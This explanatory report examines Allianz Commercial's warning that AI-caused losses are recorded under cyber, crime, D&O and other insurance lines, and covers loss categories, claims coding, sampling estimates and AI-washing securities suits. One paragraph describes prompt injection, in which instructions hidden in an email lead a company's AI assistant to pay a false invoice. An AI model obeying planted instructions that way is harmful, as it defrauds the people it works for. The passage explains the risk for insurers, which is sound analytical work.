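# Allianz Commercial's warning that AI losses are hidden inside existing insurance policies

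## What did Allianz Commercial say?

Allianz Commercial, the part of the German insurance group Allianz that insures companies, published *Artificial intelligence: loss scenarios and claims developments* on 19 November 2026. The report covers the losses that artificial intelligence (AI) causes or worsens for businesses, and what those losses mean for insurers. Its central claim is that insurers' records understate these losses. Insurers have confirmed and recorded AI's role in few claims, but Allianz Commercial believes that AI also contributed to many losses filed as cyber attacks, frauds, product defects or disputes over how directors ran a company. It expects claims to rise sharply as more businesses adopt AI.

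Thomas Lillelund, Allianz Commercial's chief executive, argued in the press release that the "apparently modest number of confirmed AI claims" hides how much businesses stand to lose. LiveNews.co.nz reprinted the release as *Allianz* (2026). Michael Daum, who heads the insurer's AI Risk and Claims Center of Excellence, called the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". The author's note in Insurance Thought Leadership's *AI Risk Is Rising Fast* lists Daum as global head of cyber claims.

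It is less clear how many AI losses are recorded under other labels, and accounts differ in their wording. The press release says only that "some losses may be recorded" under established categories such as cyber, product liability or crime insurance. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, quotes a stronger phrase from the report itself, that AI losses are "frequently underreported, difficult to quantify or attribute", and adds that many of them are recorded under other labels. The headline of Rosanes (2026), *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*, omits the "may". The volume of coverage adds little support, because some of it repeats the press release, which Gibson (2026) ran almost unchanged as *Reported AI losses understate true risk*.

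None of these accounts gives a figure for the missing losses. In a story published by Ostfriesen-Zeitung as *Allianz*, the German news agency dpa reported that nobody knows how large AI losses already are. Other insurers have the same problem. According to ANZIIF's *Understanding AI Exposures* (2026), the Lloyd's Market Association, the trade body for underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market in London, ran an opinion survey in mid-2025 because it had no credible underwriting or claims data on AI.

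### What changed between July and November

Allianz had made much of this argument four months earlier, in *AI Risk*, a July 2026 article on the group's website. In it, Daum called the claims picture "relatively calm" but warned against taking comfort from that. *AI Risk* described a large "grey area" of incidents in which AI probably played a part that nobody can prove. Phishing, where a criminal sends a deceptive email to get a password or a payment, shows the difficulty. A well-written email may contain no evidence of whether a person or a language model wrote it, so the claims handler has no firm basis for recording AI as a factor.

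Daum infers from the grey area that AI involvement is "highly likely" in many such cases. That seems reasonable for cyber attacks as a class, since criminals have AI tools and good reason to use them. But it is a weak basis for estimating the size of AI losses. AI probably wrote many phishing emails, but an insurer can't infer from that which of its claims involved one, or whether an email written by a person would have done the same damage.

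The July article also explains the forecast of more claims. AI systems work by probability, so even a well-built system will produce some wrong outputs, and a company that uses one at scale will meet those errors often. A system that made 500,000 decisions a day and got one in 10,000 wrong would make 50 errors a day. However, an error becomes an insurance claim only if it costs somebody money, the loss falls under a policy, and somebody asks the insurer to pay. Allianz doesn't say how often each of these happens.

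Allianz's other argument for a rise is that losses have historically lagged behind adoption. A lag would explain why there are few confirmed claims today, but so would a risk that is smaller than executives fear. Allianz's claims analysis also found materially lower costs from data breaches and business interruption at organisations that use AI to prevent and detect problems. Wider adoption should therefore reduce some claims while increasing others.

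What did the November report add? The most useful addition, to my reading of the dispute's logic, is about filing.

The July article dealt with losses in which nobody can prove AI's role. In November, Allianz also pointed to losses whose records omit AI's role even though it may be obvious. When shareholders sue a company for exaggerating what its AI can do, the complaint names AI, but the insurer files the case under directors' and officers' insurance because that policy pays the claim. According to Hinton, most insurers are not yet set up to track AI-driven claims, and Allianz is building a framework that sorts claims by cause of loss and is meant to work across every line of business.

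The November report also added four categories of loss, a few case descriptions, and counts of incidents and lawsuits. Allianz Commercial had said in July that claims data "may underestimate" the risk, but by November Daum was almost certain that it did and saw a wave of claims starting to build. The new material shows that disputes over AI are multiplying, but it does not measure how many AI losses insurers have missed. It therefore supports the forecast of more claims better than it supports the warning that many losses are already hidden.

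### The insurance terms, through one company

Tarnwick Lifts, an invented company, builds forklift trucks, advises customers on warehouse layout, and has shares on a stock exchange. Each year it buys several insurance policies. A policy is a contract in which Tarnwick pays a premium and the insurer promises to pay for certain kinds of loss, on stated conditions, for a stated period, usually a year. A claim is Tarnwick's request for payment under that contract. Insurers also use "claim" for an injured outsider's demand against Tarnwick, so a single lawsuit can be a claim in both senses.

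Suppose Tarnwick's cyber policy has a limit of €10 million, which is the most the insurer will pay, and a deductible of €250,000, which is the part of each loss that Tarnwick pays itself. If an attack costs €3 million, the insurer pays €2.75 million. If it costs €14 million, the insurer pays €10 million and Tarnwick pays the other €4 million. If it costs €200,000, the insurer pays nothing and may never hear of it. An exclusion is a clause that removes some kind of loss from the cover altogether. Cyber policies commonly exclude war, for example, and where that exclusion applies, the insurer pays nothing, whatever the limit.

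Allianz's press release describes AI-related claims with values "in the millions of euros". Netzwoche's *KI beschäftigt Versicherer mit Forderungen in Millionenhöhe* (2026) specifies that these are reserve values. A reserve is the money an insurer sets aside for a claim, based on its estimate of what it will still have to pay. Large claims can take years to settle, and the insurer revises the reserve as facts come in. Allianz has therefore not necessarily paid these sums, and the cases could end up costing less or more.

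Insurers sell policies and record claims by line of business. Tarnwick buys these:

| Line of business | What it covers | A loss at Tarnwick |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Losses from attacks on, or failures of, computer systems and data | Attackers lock the factory's computers and production stops |
| Crime | Money or property lost through theft or fraud | A clerk pays a false invoice |
| Directors' and officers' (D&O) | Claims against directors and officers, and often the company, over how they ran it or what they told investors | Shareholders sue over a misleading sales forecast |
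| General liability | Injury or damage that the business causes to others | A visitor falls on the factory floor |
| Product liability | Injury or damage that a product causes | A truck's brakes fail and it hits a worker |
| Professional liability | Loss that faulty advice or services cause | A customer loses money on a badly planned warehouse |

The boundaries between policies depend on their wording, and one event can lead to claims on several policies. If the attack on the factory leads shareholders to sue the directors for neglecting security, Tarnwick may claim on both its cyber policy and its D&O policy, and its insurers will record the claims under separate headings.

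Policies also differ over which year's contract has to pay. "Occurrence" policies cover harm done during the policy year, whenever the claim arrives. "Claims-made" policies cover claims brought during the policy year, even if the conduct behind them is older. Suppose a Tarnwick truck injures a customer's worker in June 2025 and the worker sues in March 2027. If the product liability policy is on an occurrence basis, the 2025 policy pays, even though it ended more than a year before the suit. Now suppose the directors misled investors in June 2025 and the investors sue in March 2027. D&O cover is normally claims-made, so the 2027 policy applies, provided it covers conduct from 2025 and Tarnwick reports the suit on time.

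An insurer that sold occurrence cover in 2025 may therefore still be receiving claims for that year in the 2030s, and it can tell little from its current records about how much it will eventually pay. The difference between occurrence and claims-made policies also determines how quickly an insurer can stop covering AI losses. If it adds an AI exclusion to its claims-made policies for 2027, the exclusion can also remove cover for suits that arrive that year over older conduct. Adding the exclusion to its 2027 occurrence policies does not affect those from 2025 and 2026, which still cover harm done in those years.

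### What "hidden" can mean

Tarnwick's insurers could have "hidden" AI losses in different senses, and the difference affects what they will have to pay. Suppose a fraudster uses AI to clone the finance director's voice and talks a clerk into sending €400,000 abroad. The crime insurer pays the claim, less the deductible, and records it as payment fraud. This loss is hidden only because it was recorded under another label. Labelling it as AI would raise the number of confirmed AI claims without changing the insurer's total payments, but the insurer could then spot a trend sooner, adjust its prices and notice the same cause in other lines of insurance.

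Some losses are never reported. If Tarnwick's planning software ordered the wrong parts for several weeks, at a cost of €150,000, the managers might never trace the waste to the software, might see that the sum falls below the deductible, or might assume that no policy covers it. The insurer would then receive no claim, so rereading old claims files would not reveal the loss. Tarnwick would bear the cost itself, possibly for good, since reporting a loss late can forfeit the cover. Where insurers do expect late reports, they already hold general reserves for losses that have happened but have not yet been reported. Part of that money may be for AI losses that the insurer has never identified as such.

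An exposure is what an insurer could have to pay under the policies it has sold, whether or not a loss has happened. Tarnwick has sold 5,000 trucks with an AI braking system and none has failed, but its product liability insurer still has an exposure. The insurer can estimate how likely a failure is and how much it would cost, but it has no past losses of this kind to count. Lillelund's phrase, "exposures for businesses", is broader, because a business can also suffer losses that none of its policies covers.

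Allianz's statements refer to all of these at different points. The passage about established categories concerns losses recorded under another label. Daum's remark that many incidents "go under the radar" could describe those losses or unreported ones, and Daum then mentions "hidden exposure" and a future wave of claims in the same quotation. Each needs its own evidence. For example, if an insurer re-examined its fraud files and found AI in a third of them, it would learn a good deal about fraud but nothing about whether the brakes on Tarnwick's trucks will fail.

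## What counts as an AI loss, and why do claims records miss it?

Before an insurer can count its AI losses, it has to decide what part AI must have played in a loss. Allianz Commercial sorts losses by what AI contributed. Checking only whether AI was in use is a poor test, because most large companies now run AI somewhere, and a chatbot, spam filter or forecasting program was probably running when the loss happened.

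### Allianz's four categories

The definitions come from the press release that LiveNews.co.nz reprinted. A direct AI loss is caused primarily by an AI system's wrong action, decision, recommendation or output. In an AI-related loss, AI is a "material factor", but the loss stems from something broader, such as poor governance, a legal dispute, a damaged reputation or trouble with a third party. Allianz's example is a lawsuit over AI washing, which means overstating what a company's AI can do. An AI-accelerated loss comes from malicious activity, such as a cyber attack or fraud, that AI enabled, enlarged or sped up. An AI-dependency loss begins with an event that AI did not cause, but lasts longer or costs more because the business relied on AI without an adequate fallback.

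Each definition implies a version of what lawyers call the "but for" test: but for the AI, would the loss have happened, or been as large? Applied to Tarnwick Lifts, the invented forklift maker, the questions look like this:

| Category | Question for the claims handler | Invented loss at Tarnwick |
|---|---|---|
| Direct AI loss | Would the harm have happened if the AI had given the right output, or if Tarnwick had not used it? | An AI planning tool designs a warehouse with aisles too narrow for the trucks |
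| AI-related loss | Would the dispute exist if Tarnwick had not used AI, or had not talked about it? | A supplier sues because staff pasted its secret drawings into a public chatbot |
| AI-accelerated loss | Would the criminals have succeeded, or taken as much, without AI? | A gang uses AI to send every clerk a convincing false invoice, and one clerk pays |
| AI-dependency loss | Would the stoppage have been as long or as costly if Tarnwick had relied less on AI? | A flood cuts off the AI scheduling system, and nobody remembers how to plan deliveries by hand |

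All of these questions depend on what "without AI" means. If Tarnwick had no planning tool, a person would have drawn up the layout, and people make mistakes too. Suppose its human planners would get 10 layouts in every 1,000 wrong and the AI tool gets 5 wrong. The insurer then receives five direct AI losses instead of ten ordinary claims for bad advice, so AI has halved the total. The Lloyd's Market Association made a similar comparison in its write-up of a 2025 survey of underwriters, saying that relying on AI for tax calculations or legal research may be like relying on junior staff, with the difference perhaps a matter of scale. A count of AI claims therefore can't show by itself whether AI is costing insurers more.

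For AI-accelerated and AI-dependency losses, the question is usually how much of the loss is due to AI. Suppose the flood costs Tarnwick €3 million, but would have cost €1 million if the warehouse staff could still plan deliveries by hand. Reliance on AI then accounts for €2 million. A handler who marks the whole claim as AI overstates AI's part by €1 million, while one who leaves it unmarked misses €2 million. Allianz's Michael Daum made a similar judgement about a retailer's outage, which he thought contributed less to the loss than the retailer's dependence on AI. Someone has to estimate the €1 million, because it is what a less automated Tarnwick would have lost, and a company that has used AI for years may have no record of how it coped before.

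The AI-related category has the loosest threshold, since AI need only be a "material factor". In an AI-washing suit, the software may have worked perfectly or never existed, so the loss would have happened even without the AI. The claims handler has to ask whether it would have happened without the company's statements about AI.

Allianz's scheme also has no explicit category for AI that was present but made no difference to the loss. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four roles AI may have: the cause of a loss, the tool someone used to bring it about, the product that failed, or merely part of the factual background. Claims departments need the last category because, without it, a handler who finds the word "AI" in a file can easily label the claim "AI-related", and the count grows with the number of files that mention AI.

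### Where the categories overlap

The November report acknowledges that the boundaries between AI claims and other claims are unclear. Its example, according to Hinton, is a facial recognition tool that violates privacy, which an insurer could treat as an AI claim, a privacy claim or both.

A shop might use facial recognition at its doors to spot known shoplifters. If the software mistakes an innocent customer for a thief and a guard detains them, the claim is a direct AI loss because the output was wrong. If the software identifies everyone correctly but the shop broke a privacy law by using it without consent, the claim looks AI-related. If thieves later steal the stored face scans, the shop has an ordinary data breach with AI in the background, unless the thieves used AI to break in, which would make it AI-accelerated. A single lawsuit could allege both the mistaken identity and the missing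 consent, so the insurer would need a rule on whether one claim may be assigned to two categories.

Some claims of this sort already exist. In Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026), which draws on the company's own cyber insurance claims, suits over wrongful data collection made up 16.7% of claims in the first half of 2026, up from 7.3% a year earlier. The group includes suits under Illinois's biometric privacy law, which restricts the collection of face scans and fingerprints, and suits over website tracking, many of which may not involve AI. Resilience reports them together, so the share that Allianz would call AI-related could be large or tiny.

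Prompt injection blurs a different boundary, the one between direct and AI-accelerated losses. In this attack, somebody hides instructions in a text that an AI system will read, and the system follows them. If a criminal's email leads Tarnwick's AI assistant to pay a false invoice, the loss seems direct because the assistant took a wrong action. It also seems AI-accelerated because the activity was malicious, although the AI belonged to the victim. Two careful handlers could file this claim differently without either making a mistake.

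### CyberCube's map of events and policies

In September, CyberCube (2026), which sells risk analysis to insurers, published a scheme that starts from the other end. Allianz takes a loss that has happened and works back to AI's part in it. CyberCube takes a type of AI failure and works forward to the policies that might pay. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, sort the failures into six "event families", which match Allianz's categories only roughly:

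| CyberCube's event family | What goes wrong | Nearest Allianz category |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | The AI's design, data or output breaks a law or infringes somebody's rights | AI-related |
| Output generation failure | The AI gives bad information and a person acts on it | Direct |
| Automated decision failure | The AI itself takes a bad decision or action | Direct |
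| AI physical perils | A bad decision by the AI injures people or damages property | Direct, or AI-accelerated if somebody intended the harm |
| Adversarial exploitation | Somebody attacks with AI, or attacks an AI system | AI-accelerated, in most cases |
| Supply chain and dependency failure | An AI model or service fails, or its provider withdraws it | AI-dependency, in part |

The categories at the bottom of the table match least closely. CyberCube's dependency family covers failures within the AI supply chain, such as an outage at a model provider. Allianz's dependency category covers events that AI did not start, so it includes the flood at Tarnwick, which has no obvious place in CyberCube's scheme. AI washing is also missing from the events that Laux and colleagues list. CyberCube separates bad information from bad decisions, while Allianz combines them. The distinction matters to insurers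 because when a person acted on an AI's bad information, that person's judgement becomes part of the dispute.

The mapping is a grid with the six families as rows and eleven types of policy as columns, including cyber, crime, D&O, general liability, property, product liability and standalone AI cover. In each of the 66 squares, the insurer marks whether its current policies cover the loss, exclude it, or are silent or unclear. Laux and colleagues leave the squares blank because the answers depend on each insurer's wordings and appetite for risk. Tarnwick's insurer might mark output failure as covered under professional liability, unclear under general liability, and excluded under crime.

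Leung and colleagues built a much finer grid, with 55 threats against 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions, and filled in all 1,430 squares themselves. Three people coded each square independently from the same evidence, discussed their disagreements, and used the more cautious code for any they couldn't resolve. Their evidence was mostly public material such as product pages, regulatory filings and trade reporting, so they measured what insurers say they cover. An insurer filling in CyberCube's grid can check the actual contracts, but its answers won't be comparable with anyone else's.

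Neither grid contains any claims, but a claims department could use a completed one to decide where to start searching, instead of rereading every file. If an insurer marks a square "covered" or "silent", AI claims of that type may already be in the files for that line of insurance under another name.

### One claim, from notification to settlement

An AI loss can be recorded under another name. Suppose a planner at Tarnwick is designing a warehouse for a furniture importer. Short of time, the planner uses a private account to ask a public chatbot to check the aisle widths. The chatbot gives widths that are 30 centimetres too small. The importer installs the racks, finds that the trucks cannot turn, and spends €600,000 on moving everything. It then demands that money from Tarnwick, whose professional liability policy has a deductible of €100,000.

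The claim begins when Tarnwick's risk manager notifies the insurer of the importer's demand. The manager reports a faulty layout, because that is what the importer complained about. Tarnwick never approved the chatbot, and the planner has good reason not to mention it. Hinton lists unapproved use and AI features inside ordinary software among the reasons AI claims are hard to see. The AI features may be harder to address, since an honest planner could have clicked a "suggest layout" button without knowing that a machine-learning model produced the suggestion. Hinton also recalls Erin Kenneally saying on a 2025 podcast that AI is now so deeply embedded that its role in a loss is hard to identify.

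The insurer probably couldn't have known from its own information. Underwriters who answered the Lloyd's Market Association's survey found it difficult to complete, partly because insurers are remote from their customers' use of AI and collect little data on it when they sell a policy. According to Laux and colleagues, an outside scan of a company's systems can show that it uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but can't easily show what the company uses it for. Questionnaires help somewhat, but a company may change how it uses AI within months of answering one.

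The handler next assigns the claim to a line of business. Tarnwick's claim correctly goes to professional liability because the importer relied on professional advice and lost money, and the technology behind the loss doesn't affect that choice. Chubb, another large insurer, likewise expects many AI incidents to appear as familiar claims for fraud, privacy breaches or negligent advice. The Lloyd's Market Association (2026) drew up scenarios that include a ship running aground when its AI navigation fails and a smart thermostat malfunctioning and damaging fine art. Marine and fine art insurers would record these losses in separate departments that may never compare files. Laux and colleagues also found that insurers' cyber teams usually handle AI questions for every line of business, so the people who know what to ask may never see Tarnwick's claim.

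The handler then picks a cause-of-loss code from a list, often before anybody has investigated much. For Tarnwick the choice might be "design error" or "negligent advice". Cyber insurance has some of the most detailed claims data, but it has no separate heading for AI either. Resilience sorts every loss by its point of failure into social engineering (tricking a person into giving access or money), governance, vendor, vulnerabilities or other. In NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study*, which covers 10,402 claims, the chart of causes lists nine, including ransomware, hacking, phishing and staff mistakes. It groups everything else, including unknown causes and any below 1%, into one remainder. A handler may write "the customer used a chatbot" in the free-text notes, but nobody can count such remarks without reading the files.

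Adding "AI" to the list of causes would not solve this if a handler can choose only one, because a cloned-voice fraud would be recorded as either social engineering or AI, and the record would omit the other. A separate field for AI's role, with "unknown" among the answers, would avoid forcing that choice. Insurers already classify claims in more than one way. In Resilience's figures for the first half of 2026, extortion accounts for 73% of losses by cause, and social engineering accounts for 85.3% by point of failure. These add up to more than 100%, so many of the same losses must carry both labels.

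An adjuster establishes what happened and what it cost. At Tarnwick, the adjuster compares the layout with the truck's turning circle, finds the error, and interviews the planner. The chatbot conversation is in a private account, unless the planner has deleted it. Repeating the question may not reproduce the mistake, because a chatbot's answers can vary and its provider may have changed the model since. The evidence is worse for attacks by outsiders. In its July article, Allianz extends the problem with phishing emails to malware. The malware may still be on the victim's computers, but the evidence of how it was written is on the criminal's machine.

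An adjuster could sometimes find out with more effort, but the insurer has little reason to pay for that work. To settle the claim, Tarnwick's insurer needs to know whether the advice was negligent, whether it caused the importer's loss, how large the loss was, and whether the policy covers it. Tarnwick is responsible for its planner's work whether the wrong number came from a chatbot, a spreadsheet or a tired colleague, so the insurer owes €500,000 in every case. Paying a specialist €40,000 to recover the conversation would improve the insurer's statistics but wouldn't change the settlement.

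Policy wording can give adjusters even less reason to ask whether a loss involved AI. When the Lloyd's Market Association reviewed its model cyber clauses, it treated AI as a kind of software, which puts it within the clauses' broad definition of a "computer system". If cover depends on that definition, an adjuster who has shown that a computer system failed doesn't need to ask whether the system was AI.

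Insurers do sometimes have a reason to establish AI's role in a loss. If the policy excludes AI losses or expressly covers them, AI's role determines who pays. It also matters in subrogation, when an insurer pays a claim and then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. If an AI supplier sold Tarnwick a defective planning tool, the insurer could recover up to €500,000 by proving it. Some lawsuits also name AI in the complaint, so it appears in the claim file without any work by the insurer. As more policies mention AI, insurers will investigate its role more often, and the number of confirmed AI claims will rise even if AI causes no more losses than before. A future increase would therefore not be enough to prove Allianz's forecast.

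The gaps also compound. Suppose that policyholders mention AI in 40% of the claims where it played a part, that handlers record it in a form that can be counted in half of those, and that investigators confirm it in half of the recorded claims. The insurer then has 10% of its AI claims on record, although no single step lost more than 60%. These rates are invented, and nobody appears to have measured the real ones.

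### Who records AI's role now?

Allianz is building its cause-of-loss framework to close this gap, but Hinton reports no list of codes or rules for using them. If Allianz codes the cause separately from the line of business, it can add up AI's part in professional liability, cyber and D&O claims while keeping each claim in the line that covers it.

A framework that spans lines of insurance can also lead to double counting. If an AI failure at Tarnwick leads to one claim from a customer and another from shareholders, two departments may each record an AI claim. Allianz would have to link the files to see that a single event caused both. It will also need to update a claim's AI code over time, since AI's role may emerge long after a handler opens the file.

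The framework's usefulness outside Allianz depends on whether other insurers adopt the same definitions. There is little to compare it with so far. The Lloyd's Market Association ended up with opinions from 144 respondents instead of claims data. NetDiligence collects claims on a large scale, but it does not list AI separately in the causes of loss it publishes.

Resilience comes closer than either because it has looked for AI in its claims, but the number of AI losses in them depends on the definition. It found no losses in the first half of 2026 from what it calls AI-specific attacks, which include prompt injection, exploitation of models and misuse of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). It also found no claim that pointed to a fully automated attack. Yet Resilience believes that attackers have used AI to improve social engineering "across the board", and social engineering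 produced 85.3% of the half-year's losses. If the definition includes every loss that AI may have made more likely, AI losses could make up as much as that share.

There is good reason to doubt the upper figure. Resilience does not claim that AI was involved in all of those losses, or that they would have been smaller without it. Social engineering's share was 17.7% two years earlier, but the share from incidents at vendors fell from 81.5% to 2.3% over the same period, which would have raised the other shares even if social engineering had cost no more than before. Only 3.4% of the half-year's claims produced a loss, so a few expensive cases can change these percentages a lot. Even a confirmed AI incident may not appear in a tally of losses. Resilience describes a fraud with cloned voices in which it recovered the whole payment, so there was no stolen money to count.

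### A worked undercount

An insurer can still estimate how many AI claims it has missed by re-reading a random sample of old files. In an invented example, an insurer has 1,000 claims, and its handlers have flagged 6 of them as involving AI. It picks 200 of the other 994 at random, and a trained reader checks each file for evidence that AI was a material factor and finds it in 11 of them.

Eleven in 200 is 5.5%. If the same proportion holds across all 994 unflagged claims, about 55 of them involve AI. With the 6 already flagged, the total is about 61. The insurer would then have flagged roughly one in ten of the claims that involve AI.

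The reader saw only 200 files, so the estimate depends partly on chance. Another random 200 might have contained 7 AI claims, or 16. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which for a proportion is the square root of p × (1 − p) ÷ n. Here p is 0.055 and n is 200, which gives about 1.6 percentage points. The error falls to about 1.4 points because the sample includes a fifth of the unflagged files. A 95% range extends about two standard errors either side of 5.5%, from 2.7% to 8.3% of the 994 unflagged claims, or 27 to 83 claims. Adding the 6 flagged claims gives a total of roughly 30 to 90.

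That range is wide, but it rules out the possibility that the insurer had found nearly everything. Re-reading 500 files and finding the same proportion would narrow it to about 47 to 75. Both ranges assume a random sample. If the insurer chose 200 cyber claims because they seemed likely to involve AI, it could not apply the result to its property or D&O files.

The range also assumes the reader's definition of an AI claim, and changing that definition can move the total much further than chance does. If AI was the primary cause in only 3 of the 11 claims, counting only those lowers the estimate to about 21, assuming all 6 flagged claims still qualify. If the sample also contains frauds with well-written emails, and a more generous reader counts these as AI-accelerated, bringing the number found to 60, the estimate rises to about 304. The insurer could therefore publish 21, 61 or 304 as its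 number of AI claims from the same files, so it should publish the definition with the number. Ideally, it should also have two people read each file separately, as Leung and colleagues did with three coders for their grid.

These totals count claims and don't measure their cost. If the 6 flagged claims cost €12 million in all and the 11 that the reader found averaged €30,000 each, 55 claims of that size would add €1.65 million. The number of AI claims would rise tenfold, but their cost would rise by only 14%. The sample could also miss most of the cost, because a single €40 million AI claim among the 994 would have an 80% chance of being left out. Real claims are about this uneven. Extortion made up 5.8% of Resilience's claims in the first half of 2026 and nearly three-quarters of its losses. To estimate cost, an insurer should re-read every claim above some threshold, say €1 million, and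 sample only the smaller ones.

Re-reading claims files is also limited to what somebody wrote down. The file on Tarnwick's warehouse contains a layout, a turning circle, an interview and an invoice, but no mention of a chatbot, so even a careful reader would attribute the claim to human error. To count such cases, the insurer has to ask about AI when the claim arrives, while the planner can still open the chatbot conversation.

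## How do AI disputes reach directors' and officers' policies?

An insurer can find a shareholder lawsuit about AI in its files much more easily than Tarnwick's warehouse claim, because the complaint usually mentions AI. The press release that LiveNews.co.nz reprinted describes D&O insurance as one of the most visible areas for AI-related losses, where disputes have already led companies to notify their insurers of claims. A notification only establishes that a claim exists. The amount the insurer pays depends on the outcome of the lawsuit, and many lawsuits end without any payment to investors.

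### From a statement to a payment

Suppose Tarnwick's shares trade in New York. US securities law applies to any company with shares on a US exchange, as Allianz Commercial noted in *Key risk trends for Directors and Officers in 2025*, so Tarnwick can face a class action in the US wherever its head office is.

In March, Tarnwick's chief executive tells investors that an AI tool now plans warehouses without human help, but planners redo most of its layouts. In November the company admits this and lowers its sales forecast, and the share price falls from $50 to $40. Investors who bought between March and November believe they overpaid. One of them files a class action, suing Tarnwick and the chief executive on behalf of all of them.

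Most such suits rely on Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, the main US law against securities fraud. The investors have to show that a statement was false or misleading in a way that mattered, that the defendants knew this or were reckless about it, and that the share price fell because the truth came out. Their complaint must contain specific facts about the falsehood and the intent, usually before they can demand the company's internal documents. Judges dismiss many suits at this stage. Claims under Section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers misleading documents for share offerings, are easier to prove because investors don't have to show intent. *AI-related securities litigation* (2026), a study by the consultancy Charles River Associates (CRA), found Section 11 claims in 22 of 87 AI-related suits.

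Tarnwick has 40 million shares, so the fall takes $400 million off its market value, but the investors can claim much less. Suppose they bought 10 million shares in the relevant months and still held them in November, and that the admission about AI caused $6 of the $10 fall and weak truck orders caused the rest. They could then claim at most $60 million, and might settle for $18 million. If the defendants also spend $6 million on lawyers, and the D&O policy has a $2 million deductible and a $30 million limit, the insurer pays $22 million. If a judge instead dismisses the suit after the defendants have spent $3 million on lawyers, the insurer still pays $1 million.

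A traditional D&O policy has three parts, called Sides A, B and C. Side C pays the company's costs when investors sue it over its shares. Side B reimburses the company for what it spends on behalf of its directors and officers, such as the chief executive's legal bills. Side A pays directors and officers directly when the company can't afford to cover their costs or isn't legally allowed to. Side A matters most in a bankruptcy like that of iLearningEngines, whose investors alleged that it had misled them about its AI credentials. According to CRA, the company lost 99% of its peak market value and filed for bankruptcy in December 2024, and US prosecutors indicted its chief executive and finance chief in April 2026.

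D&O policies exclude fraud, but in practice the exclusion has limited effect on claims over AI washing. *AI Washing* (2026), an article from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that most modern policies apply the exclusion only after a court has finally established the fraud, and that until then the insurer generally has to keep paying for the defence. A settlement avoids such a ruling, so the exclusion may never apply. In a 2022 case unrelated to AI, a New York federal court held that a conviction after trial was final enough for the exclusion to apply, so the insurer did not have to fund the appeal.

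Other terms can leave the company or its executives to pay. Policies usually don't cover fines, and an insurer may refuse a claim if executives knew when the policy began that their statements were likely to lead to one. An informal letter from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, may not count as a claim. But a company that reports such a letter promptly can preserve its cover under that year's policy, which is valuable if the next year's policy has an AI exclusion.

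### Overstated AI and undisclosed harm

In February 2024, investors sued Innodata, a data company, in what Haynes Boone's *AI Is Now Generating Securities Litigation* identified as apparently the first AI-washing class action. The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases the next month, against two investment advisers. This kind of lawsuit predates the name, however. CRA counted 27 AI-related suits from 2021 and 2022, including one against Upstart, a lending platform, whose investors alleged that people still did work its AI was supposed to have automated.

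Investors often struggle to prove this sort of allegation. GitLab, which sells software for programmers, told investors that its AI features would make customers more efficient and support its growth. In March 2024 it issued a disappointing forecast, and its shares fell about 21% in a day. Investors sued that September, alleging that demand for the features was weaker than GitLab had suggested and that the company couldn't make enough money from them. The judge dismissed the case in August 2025, and final judgment followed in January 2026, so GitLab had to defend itself for almost 17 months. *AI Washing* suggests that general statements about AI are hard to attack when they are technically accurate, such as when a company truthfully says that a feature is available.

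Investors sued Tempus AI, a medical technology company, in June 2025 after a short seller, an investor who profits when a share price falls, published a critical report and the shares fell about 19%. They alleged that Tempus had exaggerated its AI capabilities and inflated the value of its contracts by counting options that customers were free to decline. The lead investor dropped the case that October because it didn't have enough information to meet the pleading standard. The court dismissed the case without prejudice, so investors could in principle bring the claims again.

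*AI Washing* treats these two dismissals as a sign that investors face substantial hurdles. A Bloomberg Government commentary, *AI-Related Securities Suits Will Surge With Market Enthusiasm*, concluded nearly the opposite, that AI suits settle more often than other securities suits and that courts dismiss them less often. I would not rely much on either conclusion yet. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and many suits from 2025 and 2026 are probably unresolved, so the settlement rate could change considerably even if it is accurate for the finished cases.

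The newer allegation is that a company described its own AI accurately but didn't disclose the damage AI was doing to its business. ZoomInfo, which sells data and software to sales teams, promoted its AI products as a way to keep customers and increase revenue. Investors who sued in June 2026 accept that the products exist. They allege, according to The D&O Diary's *AI-Related Securities Litigation Continues to Evolve* (2026), that customers were leaving ZoomInfo's traditional subscriptions for usage-based pricing and for AI sales tools they had built themselves. On 12 May ZoomInfo lowered its forecast for the year, and its shares fell about 33%. The suit is at an early stage. US law doesn't require a company to disclose all its bad news, so the investors will have to show that the omission made ZoomInfo's optimistic statements misleading.

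In a similar suit against Reddit, investors say that AI summaries in Google's search results reduced Reddit's traffic and that Reddit played down the effect. In both cases the harmful AI belonged to somebody else. An underwriter who asks Reddit only about the AI it uses could therefore miss the risk, and a company that uses no AI could face the same kind of suit.

Investors in CVS, the US pharmacy and health insurance group, allege that it secretly used AI to refuse approval for expensive care for elderly patients, and that this unsustainable practice accounted for much of its profit. On 27 August 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed part of the case and let the rest proceed, according to The D&O Diary's *Artificial Intelligence*. The ruling doesn't establish that CVS did what the investors allege, but it exposes the company to a longer and more expensive case than GitLab's and gives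 the investors more bargaining power in any settlement talks.

### How many suits are there?

Allianz reports seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 16 in 2025 and 22 by August 2026. According to Hinton, the first two figures come from Cornerstone Research, a litigation consultancy, and the last from The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability. Allianz's trend therefore combines two separate counts. It also omits 2024, when Cornerstone counted 15 (Insurance Journal, 2025).

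Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports 15 AI-related suits from January to June. The D&O Diary counted the suit against ZoomInfo, filed on 25 June, as the year's fourteenth. The totals are too close for the change of source to explain the rise from 16 to 22, although the two lists may contain some different cases.

Other counts differ more. CRA searched court dockets for terms such as "machine learning", then had people read the complaints and keep those with allegations about AI. DLA Piper's *AI-related securities class action filings are on the rise* (2025) gives the law firm's own numbers.

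| Source | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornerstone Research | 7 | 15 | 16 | 15 by the end of June |
| The D&O Diary | – | – | – | 14 by 25 June, 22 by the end of August, 28 by about the start of October |
| CRA | 9 | 23 | 21 | 7 by the end of March |
| DLA Piper | 7 | 14 | 12 by mid-September | – |

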